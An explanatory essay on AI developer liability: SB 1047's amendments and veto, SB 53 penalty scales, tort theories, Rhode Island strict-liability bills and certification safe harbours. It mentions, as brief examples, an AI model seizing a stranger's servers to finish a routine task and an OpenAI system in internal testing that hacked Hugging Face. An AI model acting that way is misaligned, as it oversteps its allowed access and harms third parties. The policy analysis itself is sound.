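Wiener's bill was harsher until mid-August 2024. As Anthropic described the earlier text, a developer would have had to test its model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance that developers had to consider.

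Nathan Calvin summarised the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that formally back a bill. The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped the proposed division and moved its main tasks to an existing agency, and removed a provision that would have made false certifications perjury.

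The change from assurance to care matters because models can behave in ways nobody expects. A developer that ran every sensible test and still missed a flaw might have failed to give reasonable assurance that the model was safe without necessarily having failed to take reasonable care.

The vetoed bill was weaker on simple disclosure breaches than SB 53, the law that replaced it. Under the bill's final text, a developer that never published its protocol would have owed no compute-based penalty unless the omission hurt someone or created an imminent threat. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order publication. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for the same failure.

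The amendment also made the state's case harder to prove. Unless there was an imminent threat, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer broke a duty and that the breach caused the harm. A company whose model had helped someone commit a cyberattack could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without it.

The state's main way to obtain a penalty before anyone was hurt was to show an "imminent risk or threat" to public safety, but the meaning of that phrase was uncertain. If "imminent" applied to both nouns, the state would have had to show that danger was close at hand, whereas if it applied only to "risk", any threat to public safety might have been enough. A released model that anyone could use to plan an attack is a threat in the ordinary sense, even if nobody is known to be planning one.

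### Whether to punish before harm

Anthropic had asked for most of these changes. In its letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators adopted its amendments. It accepted that catastrophic risks were serious and that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage them, but it objected to the state judging a company's precautions before anything had gone wrong.

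Anthropic argued from its experience of writing one of these protocols, the Responsible Scaling Policy, less than a year earlier. Its chief executive and other leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic reasoned that if the people building the models could not write clear rules at the first attempt, officials with no experience of building them might be wrong about which precautions worked. Developers would then spend money complying with rules that did not make anyone safer.

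Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. If a catastrophe followed and a weakness in the protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer is not to blame when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse.

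Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act before harm occurred if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The first two triggers resemble those that California enacted a year later. Both sides therefore accepted that the state could enforce honesty before a disaster, but they disagreed about whether it could also enforce good judgement.

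Anthropic added that its approach should appeal to people who sincerely doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, because they could decline to take precautions "at their own peril". This is the weakest part of its argument, because the public would bear most of the harm if the doubters were wrong, and a company that took the risk and happened to cause no harm would pay nothing.

Wiener and the sponsors defended the bill as a modest early step. In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener praised legislators for "working proactively" and called the bill "light touch". According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), he said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Calvin wrote that the amendments addressed worries about "premature enforcement" while still protecting the public.

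In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended text as halfway between the original and the version it had wanted. It now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One remaining concern was the yearly audit, due to begin in 2026, in which auditors would have had to measure compliance with every duty, including reasonable care. Because a state agency would have written the audit rules, Anthropic feared that the agency might end up setting safety standards indirectly.

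The other concern was injunctions, which the final bill let the Attorney General seek for any violation, even one that caused no harm. Anthropic called this "a vector for overreach". Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". Both descriptions were accurate, because the Attorney General would have had broad power to ask, but a judge would have decided whether the danger was serious enough. That limit came from existing law, as SB 1047 itself only listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the remedies.

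For a model that is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone, an injunction may matter more than a fine, because it can stop the release, while a fine only makes the release more expensive. The sponsors gave up most penalties before harm but kept injunctions. Legislators removed the explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model, but a judge could still have ordered "any other relief" that seemed appropriate.

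In its August letter, Anthropic also made a good argument against relying on disclosure alone. If transparency were the only requirement, it warned, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Anthropic wanted a stronger incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes.

The company objected to prescriptive rules at the time, but thought they might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years (between August 2026 and August 2027).

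### Newsom's veto and the replies

Senate support for the bill fell despite the concessions. Senators approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the final version by 29 to 9. Some members of Congress also remained opposed. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the California Assembly that acknowledged the improvements but found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

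Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his reasons. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, and would apply stringent standards to a large system even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting.

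He wanted a law based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he convened the expert group whose report led to SB 53. He did not reject enforcement before harm. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors". In the reasons the committee quotes, he did not complain that the penalties were too high.

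The sponsors responded the same day. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world, because so many of the leading companies were in California. In its own statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action also described the bill as the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI.

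In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi responded to Newsom's veto message line by line. He wrote that the safeguards Newsom described mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. That is a fair account of much of the bill, but it understates the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the provisions that made SB 1047 more than a disclosure law.

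Newsom's objection about size is also hard to reconcile with his later decisions. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, uses the same computing threshold and reserves its civil penalties for large developers. Trade groups raised his objection again in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. If missing small models was a serious flaw in SB 1047, SB 53 has the same flaw, although it imposes lighter burdens on the companies it covers.

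His objection about use is stronger for some harms than for others. A chatbot that summarises documents and a system that approves medical treatment call for different rules, even if the same model runs both. But for the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 dealt with, the danger may lie in what a model can do for anyone who has access to it. A developer that releases a model for summarising documents can't be sure nobody will use it to attack a power grid.

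### Smaller penalties in later bills

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which dropped both the ban on unsafe release and the duty of reasonable care. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored the new bill, along with the Secure AI Project. The $1 million maximum penalty was not in the text of early July 2025, which left the amounts blank. Later that month Wiener agreed to fill them in with a scale based on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the figures.

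| Type of violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk: first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk: subsequent violations | $10 million | $1 million |

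"Material risk" here meant a material risk of death or serious physical injury, or a catastrophic risk. The July scale therefore kept part of the idea behind SB 1047, because penalties rose with the danger even though the duties were mostly about disclosure. Hiding test results that showed a model could help build a weapon would have drawn a far larger penalty than publishing a harmless report late.

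In September legislators replaced the scale with the single maximum now in force. The $10 million figure that some secondary sources still give for SB 53 comes from the abandoned scale.

The committee's September analysis describes this as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, which is true of the highest maximum. That cut most benefited companies that might knowingly break the law in dangerous ways more than once. For a knowing and dangerous first violation, the maximum did not change, and for lesser violations it rose. A developer that published a report late by mistake, with no danger to anyone, would have faced at most $10,000 under the July scale and now faces up to $1 million. A judge would presumably impose much less for a minor error, but the final clause does not require it.

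The committee says legislators made this cut and a dozen other changes "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't say which opponent asked for which change. Legislators also dropped the independent audits planned for 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

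Those three groups argued in a joint letter that even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and that such fines would punish developers acting in good faith instead of deterring real harm. They wanted enforcement to focus on material failures and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it.

The July scale had already addressed much of the reasonable objection to large fines for small errors. Its lowest tier was $10,000, and a developer owed nothing for a first violation in that tier if it fixed the problem within 30 days. The final clause has neither the low tier nor the grace period, so developers have less protection from fines for small errors, although they have more from the largest penalties.

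The sponsors got little from their opponents in return. The committee's September analysis still listed all five groups as opposed, although the committee noted that some may not have had time to update their positions. SB 53 still became law, and it got the support of Anthropic, which praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

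SB 53 also includes several provisions that Anthropic requested for SB 1047 in 2024 but did not get, including 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours and whistleblower protections that exclude contractors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 is therefore not strong evidence that a disclosure law is enough, especially since it had warned in 2024 about relying on transparency alone.

New York also reduced its maximum penalties. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first breach of the transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations. SB 1047 would have set the same maximums for a $100 million training run, but New York's did not rise for a more expensive model. The revised act cut them to $1 million and $3 million, matching California's maximum for a first violation. It kept the threefold increase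 for repeat violations and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

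## Making developers pay the people they harm

Some legal scholars would rely mainly on damages instead of civil penalties, because damages rise with the harm. A developer liable for a thousand deaths must compensate the families of all of them, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation however many people die.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed this view most fully. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI". Developers keep the profits from a risky release, while strangers bear much of the risk. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would have reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, including precautions no official had thought of. Regulators would not have to define in advance what makes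 a model safe.

Tort law, under which people sue over injuries and other civil wrongs, applies to AI unless a statute exempts it, so legislators would not have to pass a new law first. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort law "an ambient legal phenomenon" and notes that most American attempts to write a general liability law for software have faltered. Families have already sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides that they blame on chatbots.

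### A negligence claim over misuse

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale and is one of Weil's main critics.

Suppose a criminal gets a frontier model to help him break into a hospital's computers and shut them down. A patient in intensive care dies, and her family sues the developer. They have to prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

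The family must first show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wrote in Lawfare in 2024 that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so it doesn't matter that the patient was not a customer. But judges sometimes rule that a business has no duty to prevent other people's misconduct. A car dealer, for example, does not have to check that buyers have valid driving licences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that the law should impose liability for specific applications of a technology, not for the underlying model.

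Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to exempt developers from all liability for misuse. He cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court ruling that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The ruling supports a duty to protect model weights from theft more directly than a duty to refuse dangerous requests, because the organisation had not offered the anthrax to the public.

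Negligence law also imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in limited circumstances. If a cyberattack closed banks and ports across the country, much of the harm would be lost income, and many affected businesses could recover nothing.

To prove breach, the family must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. A jury could consider how the developer tested the model, what safeguards it installed and whether the benefits of release justified the remaining risk. The company holds most of the evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' practices as "often highly opaque". A plaintiff can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but this is slow and expensive. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.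 OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a developer can be liable for negligence if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Weil argues that it cannot, because a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be negligent. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan has the better legal argument, but a jury would still have to decide how large the risk had looked before release. Expert witnesses could disagree enormously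 about the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

To prove factual cause, the family must show that the attack would have failed without the model, and that the model would not have helped if the developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the family needs evidence that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Weil argues that this may be difficult because nobody can trace a model's harmful output through its internal workings to a missing test.

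Courts have relaxed this requirement before. A federal appeals court ruled in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. An appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the crew member.

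These rulings are less useful if nobody knows which model the attacker used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of each request, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download may have no record. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can therefore reward the riskier way to release a model.

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. The attacker's crime does not necessarily protect the developer. Under the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, a defendant remains liable if the likelihood of such a crime made its conduct careless. A developer whose tests had shown that the model could plan attacks on hospitals would struggle to argue that this attack was unforeseeable. It would have a much better defence if, as in one of Ramakrishnan's examples, the model had only taught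 a beginner to program well enough to do the hacking himself later. People can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that the worst disaster may be one that nobody had considered.

Damage is easy to establish when someone has died. But victims of a catastrophe might not be able to collect full compensation, because the losses could exceed what the developer and its insurers can pay.

### Product liability

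Product liability lets people sue a company that sells or distributes a defective product, sometimes without proving that the company was careless. The hospital patient's family would have to show that the model was a product, that the developer distributed it commercially, that it was defective and that the defect caused the death.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. A California trial court had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, although it allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

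The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, which the Restatement defines as departures from the product's own design. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, but a flaw in an AI model is usually present in every copy.

The family would therefore probably have to argue that the model's design was defective. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. That test suits a chatbot that encourages its user to commit suicide better than the hospital attack. In the attack, the model did what its user wanted, and the victim was not a consumer. Other courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent.

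Product liability requires commercial distribution, which excludes several of the main catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan lists thefts of model weights, transfers to a government or an outside tester, free releases without a commercial motive, and models that a developer uses only internally. The OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face was in internal testing, so if the hack had killed someone, the family would probably have had a negligence claim but not a product liability claim.

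### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour must pay even if he took reasonable precautions. This rule, called strict liability, also applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting rock with dynamite. Weil uses both examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

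Under the most recent Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. If the developer's activity met that test, the patient's family would still have to prove that it caused the death, and that the death resulted from the danger that made the activity abnormal. They would not need to identify a precaution the developer failed to take or show that it would have prevented the attack.

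In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Weil quoted his own paper on how this test would apply to frontier AI. He thinks training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common usage with current technology, because so few organisations can afford the computing power. He expects more dispute about whether the risk remains highly significant even when developers are careful.

Ramakrishnan expects the claim to fail for two reasons. First, courts generally apply this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger had to be inherent in the activity, not the result of misuse. In the hospital case, the criminal misused the model. Second, highly capable models may become common as more companies learn to build them.

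A legislature could avoid these obstacles by imposing strict liability only for specified dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could draw the line sensibly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software, should, because the people who defend computer systems need those abilities too. He argues that any sensible line would depend on the risks and benefits of each ability, which courts already weigh in negligence cases.

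### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Even a developer that expected to pay for every ordinary accident would therefore have too little reason to prevent these catastrophes.

Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI. If a model caused a smaller harm that nearly became a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

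Some invented figures show how the punitive damages could work. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1.1 trillion, and the developer could pay $100 billion of that. The remaining $1 trillion would fall on the victims. Multiplying it by the probability gives the expected cost that the developer can ignore:

$1 trillion × 1/100,000 = $10 million

Suppose the same release carries a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. For the developer to face that $10 million as an expected cost, the punitive damages after a near miss would have to be:

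$10 million ÷ 1/100 = $1 billion

The developer would pay this $10 million on top of compensation for the near miss. It would have to count that amount as a cost when deciding whether to release the model, even though no catastrophe had happened.

The award depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the award would be $10 billion. A jury would have to choose between estimates from each side's experts, with no past AI catastrophes to check them against.

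Weil would allow these punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk, as he explained in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper. If a model given a routine task takes over a stranger's servers to finish it, better monitoring and training might have prevented both that incident and a much worse loss of control, so the punitive damages could be large. If a model misreads an X-ray because it saw too few similar images in training, more images would prevent the error but do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the punitive damages would be small or zero.

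This limit also responds to a problem Weil acknowledges, which is that companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the larger danger. A developer could, for example, train a model to avoid the particular behaviour that caused the last near miss and leave the underlying tendency alone. Weil would therefore give the link between the two risks a lot of weight when calculating damages. The proposal also depends on near misses happening. If the first serious accident were the catastrophe, no court would have had a chance to charge for the risk beforehand.

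American courts could not easily adopt the proposal under current law. They generally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference to other people's rights, whereas Weil's system would have to apply even to developers that had been careful. The US Supreme Court also ruled in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards will rarely be constitutional if they exceed a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages. If the near miss in the example had caused $2 million in damage, a $1 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. A state legislature could change the standard for awarding punitive damages, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on their size.

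### The critics' alternative

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Many people would benefit from a clear answer, but a few might use it to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay for every such injury, it may train the model to refuse everyone. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the information was unreasonable.

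Weil responds that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits the public and still make developers pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to answer medical questions, because the developer would collect the money and still save on damages by refusing. The government would instead have to pay for particular kinds of answers in particular circumstances, which he thinks would take more expertise than a government is likely to have.

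The objection is stronger for medical advice than for help with biological weapons. Few people lose anything if a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so a rule that made developers too cautious about such requests would do little damage. Cybersecurity falls between the two, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same help.

Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or that clearly violated what people expect of a safe system, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer had been careless. He also suggests a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Either version would help the family of someone whom a chatbot had encouraged to commit suicide. Both would do less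 for the hospital patient's family, unless the jury saw helping with a crime as a malfunction.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to close a gap in the duty of care. If a developer's carelessness leads a company's AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim because the loss is purely financial. He would give developers a duty to take care that their models do not commit fraud or other acts that the law forbids humans to commit.

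RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), which Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is a guide to existing law for developers and policymakers. It covers harm that models cause, harm that people use models to cause, and how developers can reduce their liability. In their *Lawfare* article, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung judged that developers already have "considerable liability exposure" if they are negligent in developing, storing or releasing a system. The practical dispute with Weil is therefore about whether that exposure is enough, and whether people who are harmed should still have to prove negligence to be compensated.

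Ramakrishnan and his *Lawfare* co-authors think damages are not enough on their own. Their article treated tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulators took over, and Ramakrishnan now calls regulation before harm "urgently required". He argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff can use the results to show that the company knew. Strict liability would not remove this problem, since a plaintiff would still need to prove that the model caused the harm and could still use evidence of recklessness to seek punitive damages.

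### Rhode Island's strict liability bills

Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson tried to put part of Weil's approach into law in 2025 by sponsoring matching bills, S 358 and H 5224. Gu said the legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", in which a system causes harm that its user never intended, according to What's Up Newp (2025). Weil endorsed it as a "balanced, innovation-friendly bill".

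Rhode Island's bill *H 5224* (2025) would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone who was not using it, if the same conduct by an adult human would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. Some of these wrongs require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. If a person acting the same way would have had that state of mind, the court would have presumed that the model had it too, and the developer could not have argued that AI is incapable of mental states.

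The developer would not have been strictly liable if the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The hospital patient's family would have gained nothing, because the criminal intended the attack. They would probably have had a claim if the model had broken into the hospital on its own while carrying out a harmless instruction.

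This exclusion produces an odd result when a developer uses its own model. If its employees could reasonably have anticipated that the model would break into another company's computers, the developer could argue that strict liability did not apply because those employees were the model's users. The victim would then have to sue for negligence, although that claim would be easier to prove because the danger was foreseeable.

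S 358 had nine sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan. On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June.

Carson and three colleagues introduced a new version in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026).

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
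|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models exceed thresholds for computing power and cost | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
| Who can recover | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| Effect of the user's role | No strict liability if the user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | No liability under the bill if the user intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
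| Effect of a successful defence | Defeats the strict liability claim | Defeats every claim, including those under existing law |

The 2026 bill covers far more developers and victims, but its defences could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Both bills give a developer a defence if it proves that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The 2025 bill's defence defeated only the new strict liability claim, so the victim could still sue for negligence. The 2026 bill makes it "an absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes".

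Suppose a developer skips a cheap test that would have caught a fault in its diagnostic AI. The AI misses a tumour that a competent doctor could also have missed. The patient might win a negligence case today by showing that the developer should have run the test. Under H 8052, the developer would escape liability because its AI did as well as a competent doctor.

The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 27 February, and FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) showed no further action by April.

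### Federal and other state bills

According to Ramakrishnan, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people bring a federal product liability claim against AI developers. National rules could spare plaintiffs from having to argue in each state that AI is a product. But if the federal claim kept product liability's usual requirement of commercial distribution, it would still not cover harm from stolen weights or models used internally.

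Other states have mostly focused on companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, lets people sue over certain injuries from these services. A Michigan bill would let minors seek punitive damages, and a Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 per violation for minors and their guardians. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7350* (2026) would let people sue if a violation led them to injure themselves or led someone else to harm them. These proposals address injuries that have already led to lawsuits, but do little about stolen models or attacks on infrastructure.

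California's Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 law, applies more broadly. It prevents defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim, including carelessness if the claim requires it.

### Using a safety law in a private lawsuit

An injured bystander cannot sue under any of the three state safety laws, but may be able to use a breach of one as evidence in a negligence suit.

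The most powerful way to make developers pay the people they harm is negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law can establish carelessness. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the kind of injury legislators meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group they meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

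Suppose a large developer promises in its frontier AI framework to test whether a model can attack hospitals, then skips the test and so violates SB 53. If a patient dies in such an attack, the family could ask the court to presume that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the death. The developer could also argue that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks and that a single death is not the kind of harm legislators meant to prevent. The presumption might therefore be least useful in the smaller cases that reach court first.

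A late incident report would rarely help a plaintiff's case, because the harm has usually happened by the time the report is due. It might help the case of someone harmed in a second attack, if a prompt report would have let officials warn them after the first.

If the presumption does not apply, a jury can still consider the law and the framework when deciding what reasonable care required. SB 53's findings call for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and a plaintiff's lawyer could cite that phrase against a developer that treated a catastrophic risk as a minor one. The framework can show that the developer knew about a danger and thought a precaution was practical. In Illinois, plaintiffs will also be able to read the published summaries of the annual audits.

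The developer can use the same documents in its defence. Following a published framework is evidence of care, but a jury could still find the framework inadequate.

None of the three legislatures made the attorney general's penalty a substitute for damages. The duties in California's SB 53 add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. New York's provision on blaming someone else for the harm matters mainly in a lawsuit over damages. Illinois's act creates no private right of action, which rules out a claim for breaking the act, but a negligence claim does not depend on such a right.

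The risk of a private lawsuit gives developers another reason to promise little in their frameworks, because a broken promise can lead to a penalty and then help a plaintiff prove negligence.

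## Limiting liability for developers that pass audits or certification

Some legislators have proposed protecting developers from some claims for damages if they meet a safety standard and an outside body confirms it. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour. It gives developers an incentive because companies will spend money to avoid lawsuits. California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed one in 2025 in Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), but little of the protection was left when Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. Bills in Illinois and in Congress offered developers protection for publishing documents that nobody outside the company had to check.

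### The argument for a shield

One argument for limiting liability is that jurors with no technical training may otherwise have to decide in a negligence suit whether a developer tested its frontier model well enough. Each side hires its own experts, and jurors know that the accident happened, which makes it look easier to foresee than it was. A specialist body could examine the model before release and hold every developer to the same standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes academics and civil society experts who supported the bill. They wanted independent experts to set the standards because, they argued, AI changes too fast for traditional government agencies.

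Another argument is that uncertainty discourages useful work. A developer releasing a model in 2027 can't know what a jury in 2030 will think it should have done, so it may withhold medical advice that a careful company would offer. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, welcomed the bill's attempt to give developers predictability through voluntary certification instead of litigation. There is little sign so far that developers are holding back, since OpenAI and its rivals have kept releasing models while families sue over chatbots.

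A liability shield might also persuade developers to accept audits they would refuse if the only penalty were a small fine. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a $500 million negligence judgment at 1% a year. Full protection would be worth $5 million a year to it (1% × $500 million), so it would pay $3 million for an audit that earned that protection. If it instead faced only a $1 million fine for refusing the audit, it would pay the fine.

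But the $5 million is compensation that injured people would otherwise receive. If the audit halved the risk, the expected harm would fall to $2.5 million a year, and the victims would bear all of it. A state could instead require audits, as Illinois has, and set the penalty for skipping one higher than the audit's cost.

### One injury under four kinds of shield

How much a victim loses depends on how strongly the law protects certified developers from liability. Suppose an outside organisation certifies a frontier model in January. In March the developer's engineers learn that a minor update has made the model occasionally read pounds as kilograms, and managers postpone the fix until after a product launch. In April, while the certificate is still valid, a doctor asks the model how much of a blood-thinning drug to give a patient. It recommends about 2.2 times the right dose, the doctor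 follows the advice and the patient has a brain haemorrhage. She sues the developer for $3 million, and her best evidence is internal emails about the postponed fix.

An **immunity** removes all liability from a developer that meets the statute's conditions. A judge may be able to dismiss the case early, before the patient has obtained the emails.

An **affirmative defence** defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every part of it, but the defendant has to raise the defence and prove the facts behind it. If certification is the defence, it differs little from an immunity, because the developer only has to produce its certificate, even if internal emails show that it was careless.

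Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the patient produces evidence that it did not. Her emails provide such evidence, so she can still win. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption helps the developer most if the law requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

If certification is only **evidence of care**, the jury weighs both the certificate and the emails. The developer can argue that an independent examiner approved its testing in January, and the patient can respond that the examiner never saw the fault that injured her.

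| Shield | What the developer must show | Does carelessness still matter? | The patient's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | That it met the statute's conditions | No | She loses, perhaps before seeing the emails |
| Affirmative defence | That the certificate was valid when she was injured | No | She loses |
| Rebuttable presumption | The same | Yes, if she has evidence of it | Good with the emails, poor without them |
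| Evidence of care | Nothing, though it can show the jury the certificate | Yes | Good with the emails |

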